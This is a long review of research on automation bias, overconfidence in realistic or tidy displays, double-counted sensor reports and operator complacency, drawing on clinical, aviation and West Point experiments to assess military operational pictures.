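Wrong output increased errors by 26% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%), or about 12 extra errors per 100 decisions. People would have made most of the errors anyway because the cases were difficult, so the figure does not mean that 26% of people follow wrong advice.

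Also, not all four studies tested advice. Sowan's nurses compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, and missed more of the mistakes in the computer-generated orders. On its own, that difference is small enough to be chance. Goddard adds that very few healthcare studies stated how often the aid was right. Without that, readers can't judge how much reliance was justified.

Goddard considers changed answers a clearer measure. If a doctor had the right diagnosis before consulting the software and a wrong one afterwards, the doctor's own ignorance can't explain the error. In four studies that recorded answers before and after, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. These are percentages of all cases, including those in which the software helped, so they are not comparable with the 65% in Skitka's experiment. In one of these studies, from 1999, software turned wrong diagnoses into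 right ones in 12% of cases and did the reverse in 6%. In another, from 2005, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers went from right to wrong.

Some studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images found no automation bias. One suggested explanation is that radiologists could easily dismiss the software's false marks because they looked different from the radiologists' own mistakes. Operators can't recognize a wrong track on an operational picture in this way.

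### The difficulty of checking

Human-factors researchers used to link automation bias mainly to multitasking, where a person with several tasks leaves one of them to the machine. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found the bias in single tasks as well, typically diagnostic tasks in which the aid's output was hard to verify. They suggest that the mental effort a decision requires matters more than the number of tasks. They also warn that few studies tested the bias statistically against a control group.

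An automated aid is easy to check when the user only has to glance at a gauge. To check a computer's reading of an ECG, a doctor has to interpret the whole recording again, which is the work the computer was supposed to save. Checking a track that software has merged from several sensor reports can be even harder, because the operator may have to find out which sensors contributed to it and then compare their reports.

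A direct test only partly supported the idea that effort is decisive. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had participants prescribe drugs in simulated cases with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors. Incorrect ones increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the condition, and commission error rates ranged from 51.7% to 65.8%. More complex cases and interruptions made no difference, although both should increase mental effort. In related prescribing research, however, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when they had incorrect support than when they had none, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors.

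### Studies of AI advice

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. Some effects are much larger than those in Goddard's four studies. In one experiment, 15 heart specialists in training interpreted about 85% of ECGs correctly without help and 42% when given a wrong automated diagnosis. For 15 other doctors, accuracy fell from 86% to 27%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among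 very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the results do not measure the performance of any actual product.

Other experiments in the review found no general tendency to defer to AI. In a study of decisions about teachers' contracts, participants were more likely to follow the software's low score and end the contract when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Two further studies found no automation bias and attributed their results mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. People who follow wrong advice may therefore be using it to support a conclusion they had already reached. The review can't show how common each pattern is, because Romeo and Conti searched for papers that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, and may have missed experiments in which people used AI sensibly.

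In one experiment, people were significantly more likely to agree with an AI's wrong suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. In another, making people answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it reduced over-reliance compared with showing them explanations, though participants preferred the explanations, which took less effort. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a study in which clinicians became more confident with a chatbot's support even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

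### From clinics to command posts

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, applied these concerns to military command in a 2004 paper on decision support for time-critical work. She argued that people tend to accept a computer's solution as correct and stop looking for contradicting information, especially under time pressure. Her argument draws largely on aviation research, so it gives a reason to expect automation bias in command and control but doesn't establish how often it occurs there.

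Civilian experiments give some support to her point about time. Romeo and Conti describe one in which people made a first judgement and then saw the AI's answer. Those with less time for the final decision stayed closer to the AI's answer, and those with more time to study the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effect was weaker in tasks that required more logical reasoning, such as spatial puzzles.

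Direct military evidence was scarce for a long time. Only three of the 74 studies in Goddard's review were military. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide what they call the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

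Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified 10 aircraft with some of these features hidden, and had either 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The text described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

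The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, because a missing feature made the answer impossible to verify in the harder ones. Civilians changed their answer to match wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

### What the percentages count

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, because the experimenters chose at random whether it would be right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, which better measures how often people follow an aid when it is wrong. They adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, and found rates of 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

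Even these figures understate how often wrong advice changed a correct answer. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted only the participants whose first answer was right, and the others had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, civilians were right 52% of the time and cadets 77%. If their first answers in the main rounds were equally accurate, civilians changed about 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and cadets about 11%. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features.

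The cadets did better on every version of the measure, but their training may not be the reason. All the civilians took part in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to many people. The researchers argue that the dates matter little because the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge, but no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the year from that of attending West Point. The cadets were also all at an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did received a small course credit.

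One result does suggest that the cadets used the advice more carefully. Across both kinds of adviser, they changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For the civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, but the participants could not have known that, so it was sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser.

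Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study suggests that people who know very little about AI tend to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge rely on it too much, and those with the most knowledge are the best calibrated. The most knowledgeable group was small, however. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

The experiment tested only errors of commission. Observing an omission would have required rounds in which the aid gave no advice but participants still had a chance to act. When there was no advice, participants gave one answer and moved on to the next aircraft. The cadets' low error rate is therefore no evidence that they would notice an aircraft the software had failed to report.

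### Is rejecting good advice the bigger problem?

Kahn and colleagues also counted rounds in which participants did not follow correct advice. The shares were 45.1% for civilians and 44.4% for cadets, far higher than the shares in which participants followed wrong advice. On these figures, algorithm aversion looks much more common than automation bias, so a military that trains its officers only to avoid over-reliance might be addressing the less common error.

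But the counts appear to include people who already agreed with the advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer to match it. Each civilian had five easier rounds, and 45% of rounds had AI advice, so the 702 civilians would have had about 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so the researchers seem not to have removed the rounds in which the first answer already matched the advice. Someone who correctly identified an aircraft, saw the AI confirm it and kept the answer would then count as averse.

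The cadets received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds and changed their answer in about 29 of these. If 77% of their first answers were right, the advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, so they accepted it in about half of those. By the same calculation, the civilians changed their answer in about 78 of the 382 rounds in which correct advice contradicted them, or a fifth. The cadets may therefore have been much more willing than the civilians to accept correct advice, although the published percentages are almost the same.

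Treating every rejection as a mistake is also wrong, because an adviser that is right half the time on a question with two answers provides no information. A participant who ignored it completely would have lost nothing on average. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment does not show that aversion is more common than automation bias, although aversion is a problem in other settings.

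### From a recommendation to a picture

The aircraft task resembles the work of an air-defence crew in that people identify an aircraft from incomplete evidence, under time pressure, with a computer's answer beside their own. Skitka's simulator adds continuous monitoring, competing tasks, and events that the aid does not flag. Both experiments show that people can follow a wrong aid even when the evidence against it is on the same screen.

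An operational picture usually offers no second source of evidence to check the software against. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and the West Point participants could see the aircraft's features. Someone reading a fused display sees a symbol that the software has produced from the sensor reports, so there may be no separate recommendation to reject and no independent first judgement to compare it with. The West Point participants had to make their own judgement before the advice appeared, which probably made them less likely to follow it than a crew whose first sight of an aircraft is a track already marked hostile.

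Errors were also far more frequent in the experiments than users would tolerate in most working systems. The AI at West Point was wrong half the time, and Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. Users have much less reason to look for the next failure when an aid fails once a month, and their vigilance may decline further over months of use. But real crews know their equipment, can consult colleagues and face consequences that students in a simulator do not. These differences have opposite effects on how often people follow a wrong aid, so neither the 8% for cadets nor the 65% for students can be used as an estimate for an operations room.

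## Why do people believe a tidy or realistic display more than its data warrant?

Studies for the US Navy show clearly that people overrate how well they can read realistic displays. It is less certain that a display's appearance also makes people believe the data behind it, and the measured effects are small. A tidy operational picture also gives users a reason to believe it because its parts agree with one another. This agreement is good evidence if it comes from separate sources, but a picture that repeats one report twice can look exactly the same.

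### The theory of naive realism

In the Navy studies, people repeatedly preferred the displays on which they performed worse. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) proposes that this preference comes from misplaced faith in people's ability to read information off realistic displays. The paper calls this faith naive realism, a term unrelated to the philosophical theory of perception with the same name. A display can be realistic in space, with terrain and aircraft in perspective, or in time, with symbols that move as events unfold.

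The theory starts from how people experience seeing. When they open their eyes, they see the world without effort or apparent gaps, so they conclude that vision is easy, accurate and complete. Smallman and St. John argue that all three beliefs are wrong.

Seeing is hard because a flat image could come from infinitely many three-dimensional scenes, and the brain has to settle on one. It relies on assumptions, such as light coming from above, so a patch of shading that looks like a bump looks like a dent when you turn the page upside down. Even experts have underestimated the problem. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, asked an undergraduate to program a computer to see as a summer project, and the student failed.

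People also take in much less of a scene than they think. In an experiment by Simons and Levin, a researcher asked pedestrians for directions. During the conversation, two men carried a door between the speakers, and a different person took the researcher's place. Most of the pedestrians did not notice.

Users and designers tend to assume that the best display is the one that most resembles the world, which would be right if vision really were easy, accurate and complete. Better graphics keep making this assumption easier to act on, and older design guidance also supported it. In 1968 Stanley Roscoe, a specialist in aircraft displays, recommended that displays look like the scene they represent and that their parts move as the real objects do. Smallman and St. John think this advice helped when cockpit instruments were obscure, but that later designers took it much further than Roscoe intended.

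### Distances in a 3-D view

Perspective views make distances hard to judge. An object twice as far away looks half as wide, but depth, the distance along the line of sight, shrinks faster. A stretch of flat sea takes up only about a quarter of the height on the screen when it is twice as far away. Smallman and St. John found that people judge depth as though it shrank at the same rate as width.

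Suppose a commander judges depth correctly at 10 km from the viewpoint. Two ships at 20 km are 1 km apart, one behind the other. On the screen, the gap between them is about a quarter of what it would be at 10 km. The commander expects a 1 km gap to appear half as large at that distance, so he or she judges the ships to be about 500 metres apart.

The mistake is common. It appeared in 71% of the line drawings by a large sample of psychology students and in the diagrams of one expert's textbook on perception. People seldom notice it in daily life because they judge distances accurately within arm's reach, where touch corrects them, and the error grows only beyond that. Nobody can check the distances shown on a map display by reaching out. Warnings help little if they leave out the size of the error, as "Objects in mirror are closer than they appear" does on a car's side mirror.

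### Lifelike icons and military symbols

Navy users were enthusiastic about 3-D displays that replaced the usual abstract symbols with miniature ships and aircraft, and they expected the miniatures to help them. But when Smallman, St. John and their colleagues tested naming, memory and visual search, people identified objects consistently better with the symbols.

One reason is that many real aircraft look alike, so their miniatures do too, whereas military symbols were designed to be easy to tell apart. A miniature also has to convey too many things through its shape and angle. Smallman and St. John show two aircraft icons that seem to point the same way, although one aircraft is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending to the east. Size is ambiguous too, because the software shrinks an icon to suggest distance. The researchers simplified the icon into a sort of caricature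 that kept the familiar look without the confusing detail. They report that it did very well on both performance and preference.

These results favour most operational pictures, which already use abstract symbols. They also limit what naive realism can explain, because a commander who believes a flat map of numbered symbols is not being misled by lifelike graphics. Like a realistic display, however, the map updates continuously and seems to show events as they happen.

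### Changes that nobody noticed

People can miss changes on a display even while watching it continuously. DiVita and colleagues studied naval air-warfare displays and found that people returning from an interruption often missed changes that had occurred while they were away. Smallman and St. John confirmed this and also found that detection could be close to chance for changes that occurred while people were actively monitoring a busy screen. The participants were overconfident about their ability to spot changes.

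The researchers then built a tool that detected important changes automatically and listed them in a table beside the map. The largest reduction in response time they report was 80%, and misses fell to zero. Participants had underestimated how much such a table would help. However, the researchers were testing their own design.

A later experiment compared the table with instant replay, which let users watch recent events again at high speed. Many participants, and many of the researchers' colleagues, predicted that replay would be useful. People who had replay did worse than people with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones. The table was less realistic than the replay, but it listed the changes, so users didn't have to look for them.

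On an air-defence crew's map, a track might change from "unknown" to "hostile" while the operator is looking elsewhere. When she looks back, she sees a hostile track, and nothing on the map shows that the label is ten seconds old or that it replaced a different one. If she believes she has been following the track throughout, she has no reason to look into its history.

### Whether feedback corrects the mistake

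People might lose faith in realistic displays once they see the results. A follow-up, *Naïve Realism* (2011), tested this in two experiments on terrain. Participants had to lay out and judge routes meant to stay hidden from view, using displays with different amounts of detail. They predicted which display would serve them best before the tasks and gave their opinion again afterwards.

Participants generally wanted more realistic displays than they needed. To find a well-hidden route, they needed to see the overall layout of the terrain, which a less detailed display made clearer. In the first experiment, they could judge their performance only from the task itself, and those with high spatial ability used this to correct their opinions of the displays. Those with low spatial ability did so only in the second experiment, which gave them explicit feedback.

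The result is more encouraging for training, where an instructor can show students their errors, than for an operations room. A crew there may never learn that it misjudged a distance or overlooked a change, because most such errors have no visible consequence.

### Tasks in which realism helps

Realism is sometimes useful. In 2001, St. John, Smallman and two colleagues compared flat and 3-D views of simple blocks and natural terrain, and found that the 3-D views were better for understanding shape and the flat views for judging relative position. An officer checking whether a valley is wide enough for a convoy to turn around may do well to start with a perspective view and then measure on a flat map.

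Smallman and St. John also accept other uses of realism. Firefighters have to train with smoke, heat and noise because these are part of the job. Users may also ask for realism to stop designers from removing information that users need. That worry is sensible for operational pictures, whose software discards a good deal of information before anyone sees the screen, but a more lifelike display would not restore it. A detailed 3-D model of a fighter does not show whether the track had a rival contact or when the radar last detected it.

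### Misreading a display and believing it

The Navy studies show that people overrate how well they read a display, but not that they take its content to be true. The maps in such tests are usually correct, and the participants' errors come from misjudging a distance, confusing two icons or missing a change. A person could make all of these errors and still doubt the radar, or read every symbol perfectly and believe a false one.

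The two problems may still be connected. A person who thinks of a display as a window has no reason to ask how its content got there. The pilots remembered fire warnings that had never appeared, which suggests that people can also fill gaps in a display with what they expect. But to show that realism or tidiness causes misplaced belief, researchers have to vary a display's appearance and reliability separately.

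### Cues that hide other targets

Experiments with cues come closer to testing belief, because a cue is a claim about the world. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) simulated a helmet display that laid symbols over the wearer's view. Eight Army personnel and eight civilians searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls around them. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and a marker confirmed each of these targets when it came into view. The display gave no cues for soldiers.

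In one of every ten trials, a nuclear device lay close to a tank or a soldier. Participants knew that reporting the device took precedence over everything else, and it contrasted more strongly with the background than the other targets did. It never had a cue. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier and 53% of the time when it was near a tank. They found the tanks and soldiers almost every time.

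The arrow was correct, so nobody believed anything false about the tank. The participants who missed the device made an error of omission, partly because each trial ended when they reported one target. The arrow led them to the tank quickly, which left less time to come across anything else. Tanks and soldiers also look different, which may account for part of the gap.

Half the participants in the experiment saw the more realistic cues, which were tied to positions in the terrain so that the marker sat on the tank itself. The other half saw cues in a fixed place on the display. Participants with the terrain cues found somewhat more of the nuclear devices, although the difference was statistically reliable only when the device was near a soldier. One might have expected them to find fewer, because cues that blend more naturally into the scene could absorb people's attention.

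### Realistic terrain and unreliable cues

Two of the three researchers then varied realism and reliability together in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets in terrain shown at two levels of realism. The cues were right either every time or 75% of the time. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable, so people did adjust to the cues' accuracy. When the cues were reliable, people relied on them more if the terrain was more realistic.

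Earlier accounts of what appears to be the same experiment suggest that this last result did not come from realism creating trust. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, reported that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reached the same conclusion and attributed the effects of realism to the lower visibility of targets in the more detailed scene.

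The findings are compatible if reliance and trust are different things, as Lee and See argue. A camouflaged tank is harder to see among realistic rocks and bushes than on a plain surface. An operator who can't find the tank unaided has more reason to follow the arrow, even if she trusts it no more than before. The extra reliance was also sensible, because it appeared when the cues were reliable. With only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. It does not support the claim that realistic graphics make people believe wrong information.

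### Attractive and legible charts

Research on charts offers better evidence that appearance affects belief. In *Fooled by beautiful data*, Lin and Thornton (2021) collected graphs from social media, news reports and scientific publications, and found in three studies that people trusted the more beautiful ones more. A fourth study varied how beautiful and how misleading the graphs were. People's trust changed with a graph's beauty but not with whether it was misleading. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that people judge data by their presentation.

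Beauty explains only a small part of trust. In *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025), it accounted for 12% of the variation in trust ratings. Viewers also trusted a graph more if they thought a data professional had made it. Military users know that their map comes from an official system, which probably gives it some credibility however it looks.

Legibility may matter as well as beauty. Material tends to seem more trustworthy when it is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call "processing fluency." Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong (2022), in *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations*, made charts harder to read in six ways, including blurred points, heavy gridlines and a poorly chosen scale. They asked 624 people to divide tickets for an imaginary event between two companies that would sell them, one of which presented its strategy in a clear chart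 and the other in a degraded one. Participants gave 51.8% of the tickets to the company with the clear chart and rated its trustworthiness at 3.89 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.68 for the other.

The difference is real but small, about a sixth of the typical spread between people's ratings, and fluency may not have caused it. In a separate experiment with 612 people, participants did not make reliably larger errors when reading the degraded charts, and they did not report that the charts took more effort to read. People may simply think less of a company that presents a blurry chart.

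*Visual common sense* (Feigenson, 2014) uses research on fluency to argue that visual evidence makes people overconfident in the beliefs they base on it, especially if they assume that pictures show reality directly. Feigenson is writing about legal decisions, and Smallman and St. John make a related suggestion about juries, which often give eyewitnesses more weight than stronger evidence such as DNA. Both arguments are plausible extensions of the theory rather than tests of it.

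Rating a chart also differs from making a decision in an operations room. *Vistrust* (2023) separates trust in a visualization from trust in its data, and quotes a comment that shows how much the two can differ: "I don't really believe it, but I like that it's colorful." A person who rates a chart highly may not have accepted its content, and few people who rate charts have to act on them.

If legibility raises trust even slightly, Smallman and St. John's advice has a drawback. Simple symbols and lists of changes help people read a display correctly, but they also make it look more orderly, whatever the quality of the data, and so can make a false picture a little more convincing.

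### When two reports are really one

Agreement between sources is a much better reason to believe a display than its appearance. If a radar report and a patrol aircraft both indicate that a ship is hostile, a commander should be more confident than if only one does. How much more depends on whether the two sources are independent.

Suppose that a ship is equally likely to be hostile or not, and that each source reports "hostile" for 80% of hostile ships and 20% of others. One "hostile" report makes the odds 4 to 1 that the ship is hostile. If a second "hostile" report is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1. If it merely repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Out of 100 ships with two "hostile" reports, about 6 would not be hostile if the reports were independent, and 20 would not be if the second repeated the first.

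Often nobody knows whether a second report is a separate observation or a copy of the first. The table shows the odds for different probabilities that it is a copy.

| Probability that the second report is a copy | Odds that the ship is hostile | Probability that it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10% | about 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying lowers the odds by about a quarter, because a copy always agrees with the original, including when the original is wrong, whereas an independent source would usually disagree with a wrong report.

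Philosophers have studied the same problem with witnesses instead of sensors. *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and *Against Coherence* (2005), by Erik Olsson, both treat it mathematically. Olsson argues that agreement supports a claim only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone. Agreement among ten people therefore adds no support if they all heard the same rumour or if they are all guessing.

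### How one report becomes two

A shared picture makes it easy to copy a report and mistake the copy for independent confirmation. Suppose a destroyer reports a ship as hostile, and headquarters puts that label on the common map. The crew of a patrol aircraft sees the label and copies it into their own report. A staff officer then records the aircraft as a second source for the identification. Everyone has acted in good faith, and the map looks just as it would if the aircraft's crew had identified the ship themselves. Listing the sources beside the symbol would not help, because the list would name both the destroyer and the aircraft.

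Reports can also depend on each other even when nobody has copied anything. If an airliner's transponder has failed, two warships can each send it an IFF query and truthfully report that it did not answer. The two reports are good evidence that the transponder is silent, but the second adds almost nothing to the evidence about whether the aircraft is hostile.

Software can also understate the error in a position estimate by counting one measurement several times. If four independent radars each measure an aircraft's position with a standard error of 100 metres, their average has a standard error of 50 metres (100 / √4). If one radar's measurement travels round a network and returns three times as though it were new, software that treats all four as independent will also calculate 50 metres, although the true figure is still 100. The tracker will then narrow its gate, the area in which it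 accepts new contacts as the same aircraft, and be more likely to reject the next correct contact.

Software can prevent this by labelling each measurement with its origin and counting it only once, provided that every system in the network preserves the labels. Where it can't trace the origins, it can use a cautious method called covariance intersection, which does not assume that the measurements are independent. For the two radars with equal errors, this method would keep the standard error at 100 metres, which is right if the second measurement is a copy but loses the improvement to 71 metres if the measurements are independent. A designer who wants the most precise picture will be reluctant to accept that loss, and the user sees a neat symbol whichever method the software uses.

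Gating adds to the impression of agreement. A user who reviews only the contacts kept for a track will find them consistent, partly because the gate has removed those that were not. The user can treat this consistency as evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they know which sources contributed to the track and what the software rejected.

### "Absolutely accurate"

At a conference in 2018, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, then deputy commander of US Cyber Command, said that "everybody believes those digital displays in our combat operations center are absolutely accurate", according to Breaking Defense's *Show Me The Battle*. He added that people made life-and-death decisions based on them every day, and asked what would happen if the displays were wrong.

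Stewart knew such centres well, but he gave no figures to support his remark. His "everybody" can't be literally true, since he was expressing doubt himself. He was also asking industry to build new products, which gave him a reason to stress how much depended on them.

Stewart wanted, among other products, a better fused picture. Cyber Command's operators had to combine information from many screens in their heads, which he mocked as "carbon-based fusion", and he described looking at 27 displays to work out how everything connected. He saw the danger of believing a fused display but still wanted one, because combining the information mentally was too slow against an enemy that could move in milliseconds.

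His remark also does not explain why officers believe their displays. Clear graphics or agreement among the symbols may impress them. They may also have checked the displays many times and nearly always found them right, which would at least partly justify their confidence.

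## How does judgement change as people get used to a reliable system?

Officers who nearly always find a display right have less reason to keep checking it, and if they check less, they are less likely to notice when it is wrong. Psychologists have described this adaptation in detail, but experiments support some steps of their account better than others. Some of the adaptation is sensible, because checking takes time and attention that a busy operator may need elsewhere.

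### How trust can reinforce itself

New users of an aid usually start by checking its output. Most checks confirm it, so they trust the aid more, check less often and notice fewer of its errors. An error they miss looks the same as a correct output, so it also adds to their trust. Lee and See describe a closed loop in which people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust may keep growing even if faults occasionally occur.

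The cruise ship Royal Majesty is one example of misplaced trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew may have taken each uneventful hour as further evidence that the system was working.

Distrust can also reinforce itself. Operators who distrust an aid don't use it, so they learn little about what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. Lee and See point out that a small difference in initial trust might lead one person to use an automatic controller and another to work by hand, which then widens the difference. Two crews with identical equipment could therefore develop opposite habits, even though neither started with better evidence.

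A failure interrupts the loop if the operator notices it. Trust then declines over time and recovers slowly. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

### The role of attention

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey propose a model in which the person, the situation and the automation together determine how much attention the automated task receives. People who also have manual tasks give more attention to those and less to the automated task, which seems to run without their help. They may stop looking at the automated display, or look at it without taking in what it shows.

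The review found that experts as well as beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. This is to be expected from the loop, because practice with a reliable system consists almost entirely of cases in which checking less did no harm, so it can strengthen the habit of checking less.

Choosing more sceptical operators may not help either. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency. People with high scores detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, and those with low scores detected 18.7%. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

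### Constant and varying reliability

The best-known experiment on complacency compared automation whose performance stayed constant with automation whose performance varied. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives an early account of it. In a flight simulator, twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

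For half of one group, the software caught 14 out of 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block, and for the other half it caught 9 out of 16. For a second group, the software alternated between these two rates. After 40 minutes, the second group was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed, while the first group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but did not catch up.

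*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the full results of two experiments. With 40 participants, the gap in failure detection between constant and varying reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the software's reliability made no difference. This supports the view that complacency depends on tasks competing for attention.

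The results fit the trust loop less well. People whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block were no better at catching them than people whose software missed two. If trust came only from correct outputs, the first group should have trusted the software less and watched it more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues instead drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device early on if it behaves the same way each time they encounter it.

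Other features of the experiment may have contributed. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, so they neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The software also reset any missed malfunction after 10 seconds without telling participants they had missed it. Operators of a real display can also miss an error without finding out, for example when a wrongly labelled aircraft leaves the area before anyone identifies it.

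### A direct test of the loop

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether a longer run of correct advice makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. In the experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid suggested a diagnosis. The students could check it by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for 10 seconds. They had already learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis.

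The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the final, wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Among students who had the longer session and no early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, as the loop predicts, but checking did not measurably decline. They opened 92.0% of the relevant information on average, and a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one.

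The early failure had a clearer effect. Only 4.5% of the students who had experienced one followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer sessions, the students who had experienced a failure also opened more of the relevant information (97.4%). The experiment therefore supports the claim that failures make people more careful, but it doesn't show that success makes them careless. Two hours may have been too short for carelessness to develop, especially in students who had just heard a warning.

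Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of these five seem to have looked at it without properly taking it in. A supervisor who recorded only which screens the students opened would have rated all five as careful. Similarly, a rule that operators must open the source data before acting would not ensure that they take it in.

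### When a check is worth its cost

Less checking counts as complacency only if more checking was worthwhile. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the aid is wrong, q is the probability that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and a check takes one minute and reveals 80% of errors. The check saves time on average only if an uncaught error would take more than 1,250 minutes (1 / (0.001 × 0.8)), or about 21 hours, to correct. A clerk whose errors take an hour to correct should therefore stop checking, but an air-defence crew that might shoot down an airliner should keep checking unless a minute's delay would be just as dangerous. If the aircraft could be attacking, the harm from delay includes the damage it might do in that minute.

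Neville Moray and others have defended operators against the charge of complacency. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so an operator who seldom looks at a reliable one may be dividing attention well, even though they will still miss some failures. On this view, researchers should first work out how often an ideal operator would look, and call people complacent only if they look less often than that.

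*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the idea to published data from a flight simulation. People who used constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model's ideal operator, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so something else may explain why they detected failures poorly. This conclusion depends on the penalties set in the model for looking and for missing a failure.

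### Why experience is a poor guide to rare errors

A user needs to know p to apply the inequality, but may not learn it from experience. If the system makes one error in 1,000 cases on average, 61% of users will have encountered none after 500 cases (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A user would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one.

A long run of correct outputs is informative if the user has checked them. Suppose an aid is equally likely to be good, with one error in 1,000 cases, or poor, with one in 100. If the user has checked 500 cases and found them all correct, the aid is about 99% likely to be the good one. If the user checked only 100 of those cases and accepted the rest, the probability is about 71%. Growing trust becomes irrational when the user counts the 400 unchecked cases as successes too.

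This mistake is hard to avoid because people seldom keep a record of what they checked. After a year with a display, an officer may remember thousands of symbols that caused no trouble, but not which ones anyone checked against another source.

### Where sparse checking fails

The case for sparse checking is weakest when errors are rare and very harmful. If the loss L is large enough, a check can be worthwhile even if it almost never finds anything, but an operator who judges checks by what they find will think it a waste of time. The person who decides whether to check may also bear little of the loss, as a crew that shoots down an airliner loses far less than the passengers do.

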